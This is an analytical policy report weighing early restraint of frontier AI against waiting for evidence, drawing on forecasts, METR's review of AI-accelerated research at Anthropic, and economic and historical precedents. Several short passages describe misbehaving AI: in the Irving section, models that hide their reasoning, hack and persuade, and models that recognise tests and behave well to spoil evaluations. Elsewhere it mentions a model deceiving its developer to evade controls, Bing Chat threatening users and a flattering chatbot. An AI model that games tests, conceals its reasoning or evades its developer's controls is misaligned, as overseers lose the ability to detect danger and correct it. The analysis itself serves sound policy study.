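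Benchmarks also differ in how closely they relate to harm. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5 percent in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Solving such problems does not help anyone grow a virus, but AI has since found weaknesses in cryptography, which suggests that mathematical ability can also be dangerous.

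Fast growth on benchmarks is a problem for the fourth premise mainly because evidence goes out of date. If a government spends 18 months studying a model, few people may still use that model by the time the report is finished, and the leading models may be able to do tasks 32 times as long.

### Forecasts of ability were mostly too slow

A government with good forecasts could start responding before the evidence arrives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress.

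| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
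| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The largest error was in mathematics, where the median researcher was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had put the chance of such a mathematical solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

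Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged small numbers. When progress on a benchmark is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, but it looks trivial. People are therefore likely to overlook a benchmark's earliest warning.

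A different selection of forecasts suggests that people expect AI progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the loudest public predictions, and had settled five by August. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 came true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code, become smarter than any human and join the workforce. None of these happened by the predicted date, if they have happened at all.

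Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but the two records conflict less than they seem to. Most of Todd's table covers what models can do in tests. Most of the ledger's failed predictions are about how AI would change the world, and several came from heads of AI companies, whom Todd also found slightly too optimistic. He adds that forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. AI has gained abilities earlier than most experts expected, but many of the effects have come later than the companies said they would. This pattern is worse than the reverse for dangers that depend mainly on ability, because it leaves less time to prepare for them than experts expected.

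### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The doubling time could fall if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation, from August to October 2026, into whether this was happening at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

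METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

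The range matters less for warning time than it might seem. Suppose a danger would have arrived in 21 months at the old pace. At 1.3 times that pace, it would arrive in about 16 months, at twice the pace in ten and a half, and at three times the pace in seven. An institution that needs 18 months would be late at all three of these faster paces.

There are two reasons to doubt the estimate. First, the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to publish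 its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to trust its judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says has several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to produce this effect. (Cotra did not take part in METR's investigation or see the secret version.) A model's capability depends on the amount of computation used in training and how efficiently it is used. Researchers can improve only the efficiency. Suppose each factor used to supply half of the progress. If computation grows as before, doubling total progress requires efficiency's contribution to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, so efficiency has to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computation for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery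 grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speed-up in labour, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The agreement is striking, but both numbers are uncertain. The required speed-up is larger if experiments matter more than labour, and people are bad at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

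### How late the evidence came

AI progress began to accelerate in about October 2025. The following spring, after Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. This was reasonable, because a single impressive model can be a lucky exception, and it takes several models to see a change in the rate of progress.

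Some of the delay instead arose because outsiders, however carefully they watched, had no data on the models that Anthropic uses internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could still be explained as one jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That explanation fails once the internal models are included.

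Anthropic's reports could also have been clearer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that had weaknesses, including its sample size, and it missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

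Anthropic has a capability threshold for this danger, which should speed up the response, but someone still has to decide that a model has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, nearly four months before METR published its review. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had.

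About a year passed between the start of the acceleration and a public estimate of its size, long enough at the current doubling time for the best time horizon to grow tenfold. No catastrophe followed, and METR got its answer while people could still act on it, which gives some support to the fourth premise. But METR got the answer only because Anthropic chose to give it access, and no other company has published a similar assessment.

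People who forecast AI for a living were also surprised. In 2025, the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the three reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

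Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drastically changed these forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The largest single reason for the change was the METR assessment, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

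They may have overreacted. The revision depends heavily on one company and one uncertain estimate, and they published it quickly, warning that the modelling might contain errors. But whether the August or the November dates turn out to be wrong, a government that had planned around either would have had to change its plans by a year or more because of a single report.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

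Nothing so far shows that society has to react as fast as models improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that it does not in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They divide the process into stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and is the only stage at which benchmarks measure progress. *Innovation* turns those methods into products and applications. *Adoption* is the decision by a person, team or company to use one, and *diffusion* is its wider spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a technology changes society only after passing through all of them.

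Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the history of electric power. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. To gain more, they had to rearrange their buildings, production lines and the way people worked, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will spread no faster than people and organisations can change, and slowest where mistakes have the worst consequences. They cite a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and burdened doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators require evidence before they allow many medical products.

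If this is right, people will have decades to watch AI at work in a few places before it is used everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described. They see AI as a tool that people can control without drastic measures, and they expect controlling it to become a growing share of human work. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to failures.

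Later evidence supports much of this. They would predict both the absence of large effects on employment and output and the difference between tests and real work. That difference appeared again when METR (2025) had an agent write code for real software projects. The code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. A company that discovers this will keep its reviewers, and the time they need will limit how fast it can adopt the agent.

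### Where slow adoption gives time

Slow adoption gives more warning of a danger when the harm requires wide use and somebody can refuse to use the system. A hospital can try a diagnostic program on one ward, compare its results with those of doctors and drop it if patients do worse. The warning comes before most hospitals have bought the program, and a regulator with the power to stop sales already exists. The same is true of AI that controls trains, power stations or aircraft. In these industries the fourth premise is probably true, though largely because rules require testing before use. If a government abolished those rules to allow permissionless innovation, it would lose some of the delay that makes waiting safe.

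Updates to a product that people have already adopted, such as a chatbot, can spread faster because the company does not need to persuade anybody to accept them. The GPT-4o update went to hundreds of millions of users within days, with none of the delays that electric motors met in old factories. OpenAI could reverse it just as quickly, but the response was fast only because the company recognised the fault and the harm was mostly of a kind that stops when the product changes.

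Misuse fits the account worst, because diffusion describes how fast a technology spreads to most of its possible users, and an attack needs only a few early ones. A hospital has to train staff, satisfy a regulator and protect its patients' records, but a criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out. The automated break-in that Google described in November came from one group that built one system. Slow adoption can make this worse, since the organisations that would use AI for defence are among the slow adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that attackers also have limited budgets and unreliable tools. This is true, and it helps explain why most recorded attacks have been unsophisticated.

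AI companies are another exception, because invention, innovation and adoption all happen in the same offices. The people who build a model are its first users, know its faults, and do not have to wait for a product. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Even a much smaller gain would have come far sooner than the one in factories, which took forty years.

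This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the wider economy. Even if Anthropic invents twice as fast, a hospital may still need ten years to change how it works. AI research also has its own speed limits, such as the computation experiments need, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. But Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. A danger that comes directly from a company's most capable internal model, such as theft or loss of control of the model, could arise before anyone outside the company adopts it.

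Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. That claim is sensible but too weak to support the argument for waiting. If AI had a 70 percent chance of spreading slowly and a 30 percent chance of causing irreversible harm before institutions could respond, slow diffusion would still be the median outcome.

### Irving: the answers will come too late

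Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) argues that nobody should expect to settle several basic disputes about AI safety "until it's too late to change course". He concludes that people have to act while they disagree, and should not let difficult disputes divert them. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everybody at about 50 percent, thinks decisions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and wants a pause in AI development now.

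Irving accepts much of what people who favour waiting say about how little we know, but concludes that we should not wait. If nobody can know the answers until the dangerous systems exist, waiting for the answers means building the systems. In this report's terms, the warning time is close to zero, so any response that waits for evidence will come too late.

The essay supports this by describing what a lethal system would need. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving lists four skills: hacking, to take over computers and move between them; persuasion, to get people to act for it; concealing its thoughts; and planning and coordination among many agents. Irving considers these very close to the skills companies deliberately train for. Such a system would require no further scientific surprise, which makes the list more worrying but also easier to check.

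The 50 percent figure is the weakest part of Irving's argument. Irving disclaims precision and offers it as a sign of how much is unresolved, but an unresolved question does not necessarily have even odds. Irving says that AI's capacities, its motivations and human actions all affect the outcome. If catastrophe required all three to go wrong, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of doing so, the overall chance would be 12.5 percent. To reach 50 percent overall, each would need a chance of about 79 percent. The three may well be correlated, which would raise the total. The case for acting does not depend on the exact figure, since a 12.5 percent risk would also be intolerable.

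The best reply is that researchers can test the four skills separately, and have begun to, so people do not have to settle the whole dispute at once. AI has turned out to be better at hacking than many people expected, and chatbots less effective at covert persuasion. Researchers did not need a superintelligent system to learn either of these things. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic interventions designed to control superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology, so reducing the uncertainty has to be a policy goal in itself.

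The difficulty for this reply is that a model that can hide its reasoning can also spoil the tests of its other skills. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes a certain test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one passes it 80 percent of the time because it usually recognises the test and behaves well. A pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 46 percent, while a failure raises it to 80 percent.

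Irving is therefore probably right that tests like these will not provide reassurance in time. But alarming evidence can still come early, because researchers need to catch a dangerous model only once, even if it escapes detection in every other test. Those who want to wait for a warning would then have to treat one bad result as enough and respond within months.

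## Choosing between acting early and waiting

The last premise of the argument for waiting is that restraint now does more harm than good. Whether that is true depends partly on which mistakes people can undo, because a government can reasonably risk a bad decision if it can easily reverse it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked what it is worth to postpone irreversible development of wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but it can't get the valley back once the dam is built. If the government expects to learn in the meantime how much the valley is worth, waiting has an additional value, which economists call *quasi-option value*.

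Suppose the dam is worth 65 if the government builds it this year and 60 if it builds it next year. The untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 90 or 20, with equal probability, so its average value is 55. A government that only compares averages builds the dam now and gets 65. A government that waits a year and learns the valley's value keeps the valley if it is worth 90 and otherwise builds the dam and gets 60, for an average of 75. If it learned nothing during the year, it would build the dam and get 60. The chance to learn is therefore worth 15, three times the 5 lost by delaying the dam.

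Both sides of the AI debate can use this result because they disagree about which step is irreversible. People who want restraint argue that once a company publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy them and nobody can recall them, and that no later rule can undo deaths from a pandemic. People who want to wait argue that a rule is hard to remove once an agency has hired staff and companies have set up departments to comply with it. Firms that have already paid for compliance may also lobby to keep the rule because it holds back newcomers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from academic experts, warns that early choices in both design and governance can have lasting effects.

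Rules are usually the easier of the two to undo, as the revoked White House order and the European Union's postponed duties for high-risk AI show. But delaying AI can also do permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If restraint slows medical research, some patients will die of diseases that could have been cured in time, and repealing the rule will not help them.

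Engineers could try to avoid the problem by making the technology easy to change. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, doubts that this is enough. Designers need to foresee what they will want to change in order to build in the right kind of flexibility, and in practice flexibility often becomes just a periodic review. Some dangers also come from the technology's core ability. De Jong's example is a large quantum computer, which would threaten present encryption however adaptable its design. Similarly, if an AI system finds a weakness in a cipher, changing the system afterwards does not make anybody forget the method.

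### When waiting is cheaper

A small calculation shows what the premise requires. Suppose a danger is real with probability 0.1 and would cost 100. Early restraint costs 2 and prevents it. Late restraint costs 5 and works only if a warning comes in time, which happens with probability q. The government pays for late restraint only if the danger is real and the warning arrives. The expected cost of waiting is then

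0.1 × (5q + 100 × (1 − q)) = 10 − 9.5q

This is less than 2 only if q is above 0.84, so waiting has the lower expected loss only if a government expects a timely warning more than about five times out of six. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if |
|---|---|
| None | q is above 0.84 |
| Early rules prevent only half the harm, and nobody can improve them later | q is above 0.32 |
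| Early rules prevent half the harm, and after a timely warning the government can prevent the rest for 5 | q is above 0.60 |
| One harmless case in five sets off a false alarm, and the response costs 5 | q is above 0.94 |
| Early restraint costs 10 | q is above 0 |
| The danger has a probability of 0.01 | Always |

An imperfect rule is much easier to justify if the government can improve it later. Legislators can make this easier by giving a law an expiry date or letting an agency update its technical details.

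The table also shows why one answer can't cover all of AI. For a fault in a chatbot, q is high, because the company can withdraw the product within days. For the theft of a dangerous model, q may be close to zero. A government could sensibly wait on chatbot faults and act early to prevent theft.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of risks from AGI is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate it (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). They are right that nobody can defend a figure such as 0.1 very precisely. But a government still has to choose between acting early and waiting, and its choice implies a range for the probability. If q is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 52.5 times the probability of the danger, which is less than 2 only if the probability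 is below about 4 percent. Officials who choose to wait are acting as if they believed the probability was that low.

Another weakness of the calculation is that anybody could justify almost any restraint by imagining a large enough disaster. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, then even at a probability of 0.01, waiting would be better only if q were above 0.98. The calculation works best when people have some evidence about the size of the harm, as they do for a cyberattack on hospitals, and worst for human extinction, where the answer depends almost entirely on the numbers somebody puts in.

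### What early restraint costs

Defenders of waiting can also say that 2 is far too low a figure for the loss from acting early. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Others add that a country that holds back will fall behind its rivals.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes both claims. He argues that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and that speed does not bring a lasting advantage. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that fast, he argues, it is not worth giving up safety to get it.

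The evidence for the claim about investment is thin. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules. A car maker that has to cut emissions knows what to measure, whereas AI developers often don't know how to show that a model is safe.

His point about short leads also implies that restraint by one country may prevent less harm. If rivals catch up within months, another country may build the dangerous system a few months after the first declines to. Early restraint in one country might then prevent only half the expected harm, or less, as in the second row of the table. Both what a country gives up through restraint and how much harm it prevents depend on what other countries do.

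### The precautionary principle

Many environmental treaties deal with uncertain harm through the *precautionary principle*, which has weaker and stronger versions. Under the weaker version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Governments can still weigh costs, as in the calculation above. The stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology, who must first show that it is safe.

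The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including restraint. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain protects some people from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Sunstein thought the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. A strict rule on AI might prevent an attack but also delay a vaccine, or keep a tool for finding software flaws from the people who would have fixed them.

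Sunstein still favoured a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes to which people cannot assign probabilities. Under it, a government may aim to avoid the worst outcome if doing so does not cost too much or create comparable dangers. This does not settle the dispute over AI, because people see possible catastrophes both in acting early and in waiting. Amodei, for example, fears both that people will lose control of AI and that authoritarian states will build it first.

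It is also hard to decide who should bear the burden of proof when neither developers nor critics can prove much. Under the strong version, developers would have to show that a model is harmless, but such a demonstration can be worthless if the model recognises tests. Under Thierer's permissionless innovation, critics have to make a compelling case for serious harm, often without access to the model.

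### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises productivity across many industries but may cause a disaster. In their model, society learns over time how dangerous the technology is. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people become more confident that it is safe.

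They find that when a technology's possible damage grows in proportion to its gains, faster improvement can call for slower adoption. Faster growth puts more at stake, and because most of the benefits lie in the future, society gives up relatively little by going slowly at first. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they receive the profits but do not pay for all the damage.

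Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reached a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) by changing the assumption about how people learn of harms. If they discover harms mainly by using AI, slow adoption also slows learning, and society may do better to adopt faster, find the harms and respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can later stop using the technology.

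This is the best economic support for waiting to regulate, and it fits some harms well. OpenAI learned how damaging a flattering chatbot could be by releasing one, and then withdrew it. But the same reasoning would be reckless for a harm that continues after the product is withdrawn, such as the spread of an engineered virus. A limited release can provide much of the same knowledge while exposing fewer people. If a fault affects one user in a thousand, a trial with 10,000 users would be expected to produce ten cases before millions more people use the product.

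Waiting to learn from experience is risky because a period without accidents can make people overconfident. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart on its next launch, in 1986. The good record encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. AI developers have even less reason to rely on a good record, because they replace their models every few months, and years without a disaster from weaker systems are little evidence that a stronger one is safe. Both economic models also concern adoption, so they leave out dangers from an AI system that a company is still using only internally.

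### Asilomar: restraint before proof

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but they feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread a disease or cancer genes. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

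They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Safer work needed only ordinary laboratory care, and riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

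Asilomar is a good precedent for restraining a technology before there is proof of harm. The pause was short, the guidelines did not become entrenched, and modern biotechnology developed under them. Defenders of waiting can reply that the feared accident never came, so the precautions burdened laboratories over a false alarm. That is true, but biologists could not have known it in 1975, so it does not show that the precaution was a mistake.

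The comparison also fails in other ways. Most of the researchers in 1975 worked in universities and depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Genentech, the first big company in the field, did not yet exist. AI companies have investors, customers and competitors, and governments see them as a source of national power. Biologists could also keep a bacterium in a sealed room, whereas anyone who steals a model can copy it without limit. And the participants at Asilomar mostly set aside deliberate misuse, which is one of the main worries about AI.

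### Rules that produce evidence

Waiting for information helps only if somebody collects it. Casper and colleagues therefore separate *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive limits, but they think it is also a reason to adopt process rules such as labeling now, because these rules provide the missing information.

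They list fifteen such measures for AI. Developers would have to register advanced models with the government, report their own risk assessments, allow independent ones, describe their security and report serious incidents. Other measures would protect employees who reveal violations and set up government institutes to study the risks. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place and the United States had one, an AI institute. California has since added rules of this kind through SB 53.

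Companies have reasons to produce too little of this evidence on their own. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the behaviour but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might show the document to a jury. A legal duty to document risks would remove the option of leaving them unwritten.

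Suppose that, in the worked example, a reporting rule costs 0.5 and raises the chance of a timely warning from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected cost of waiting falls from 5.25 to 2.9, including the cost of the rule, but early restraint still has a lower expected cost, at 2. If the danger has a probability of only 0.01, the rule saves less than 0.3, which is less than it costs. Evidence-producing rules are therefore a good compromise for people who take a danger fairly seriously, but people who consider the danger remote can consistently oppose them.

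The British government postponed even these measures. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe in *From Turing to Tomorrow* how a parliamentary committee decided in 2016 that further study should come before regulation. In 2018 another committee proposed an international summit on AI by the end of 2019. A policy paper of July 2022 told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". After ChatGPT came out four months later, the government moved quickly. It founded an institute to test advanced models and held the summit in 2023, four years after the proposed date. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate the development of the most advanced AI, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

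Britain's wait did not lead to a catastrophe. But the testing institute could have begun work years earlier, since it needed no proof of danger and did not restrict any company. It would then have had trained staff and tested methods when the models arrived.

### When a demand for evidence becomes a reason for delay

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have often asked for more evidence to delay regulation. They set statements about AI beside older ones about tobacco and climate change and invite readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 members of Congress opposed a California bill, SB 1047, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

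The call for more evidence about AI does resemble the earlier call for more evidence about smoking, but that does not show that it is wrong. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and people were dying of it, whereas by 2024 nobody had died in a mass-casualty event caused by AI. A better test of a demand for evidence is whether the person making it also supports collecting that evidence. Someone who opposes a limit on AI because too little is known, and also opposes reporting, outside testing and incident records, is asking for evidence that their own policies prevent.

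Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article that called for evidence-based AI policy, noting that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. They call the article's recommendations too vague to act on. Yet five of the seventeen later worked on the California report, which is much more specific. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring companies to publish safety information, protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and creating a system for reporting harm. They also say that evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical comparison, so lawmakers need not wait for observed harm.

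The two groups largely agree on the first steps, then, but they still differ over how much evidence a government should need before it forbids something. The two kinds of rule can also overlap. Requiring an outside assessment is a process rule, but if the assessor needs three months and the company may not release the model until then, the rule also limits what the company can do.

### Thresholds and what sets them off

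A capability threshold with an agreed response lets people debate the remedy before they need it. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through most of the steps to a known weapon, it will add certain safeguards or not release the model. Someone who expects such a model in 2027 and someone who expects one in 2050 can accept the same promise, and the company does not have to spend the first months of an emergency deciding what to do.

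A rule that triggers a response only after harm has occurred gives the first victims no warning. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied the rules that decide when developers must report an incident. They found that California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act mostly require harm to have occurred first. Under their reading of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may discover the theft at once but never see what the thief does with the model.

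The World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, however mild and well contained, because it may be too late to act once the number of deaths is alarming. Gomez and colleagues propose the same rule for a few kinds of AI incident, such as the theft of a model, AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a developer's loss of control over a model. SB 53 already has one rule like this, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

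The laws can also miss harm that accumulates. SB 53 deals with single incidents and includes thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to figures Gomez and colleagues cite, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. No single image would come near such a threshold. European financial rules, by contrast, require banks to add together computer failures that have the same cause. For ongoing harm, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in its rate, as banks do with fraud.

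They tested their own proposal on ten incidents, and it also had gaps. It discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case in which somebody failed to pass on a credible warning. Because they were testing their own rules, and on only ten cases, the results are better evidence of where such rules fail than of how well the new ones work.

Developers can also cross a threshold without noticing, as METR thought Anthropic might have done with its early warning threshold for automated research. This is more likely when tests are further apart. With abilities doubling every 3.6 months, a measured ability could more than triple between tests six months apart. To catch a danger in time, a company testing at that interval would have to set its threshold at less than a third of the dangerous level, and lower still if the response takes time to prepare.

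Many laws avoid this difficulty by using the computation or money spent on a model, which a company knows before training starts, to decide which models they cover. Ng's complaint that this is like judging a motor by its horsepower is fair if the law bans models above a threshold. Casper and colleagues reply that the problem matters much less if the law requires companies to register those models, since a mistake would at worst cause some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues add that lawmakers should be able to replace the measure, as well as change the threshold, when it stops tracking the danger.

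### Preparing for harm without knowing its form

Some measures work even if nobody identifies the danger in time, such as those that build *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital with offline copies of its records and staff who can work on paper can keep treating patients after a cyberattack or other computer failure, whether an AI agent, a criminal or a careless employee caused it.

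Building resilience appeals to both sides because it is useful even if the warnings about AI turn out to be wrong. It also makes waiting safer. If better preparation reduced the harm in the worked example from 100 to 60, waiting would have a lower expected loss than early restraint once q exceeded 0.73 instead of 0.84. At even odds of a timely warning, the preparation would reduce the expected loss by 2, so a government should be willing to spend up to that much on it.

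Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over restricting the technology, while Ritchie and colleagues want both resilience and a regulator for the most advanced AI, with particular attention to AI tools for biology. They disagree over whether resilience is enough. Resilience takes time to build, as the slow move to post-quantum encryption shows, and people tend to stop paying for it when nothing goes wrong. It also works best against harm of limited extent. Backups help a hospital recover from an attack because the rest of society is still functioning, but they would do little against an AI system that humans could no longer control.

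### The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier

VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most advanced AI, all called for strict limits on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies show their safety measures work before building more capable systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

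The most detailed plan came from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlines a law with five elements:

- Developers assess the risks of their models.
- Independent parties test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding.
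- Government and industry control the pace at which the most advanced AI improves.

The first three mainly produce evidence, and the other two restrain development. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This differs from a general pause, which Amodei still considers infeasible and undesirable, because companies could keep selling AI and using older models for research.

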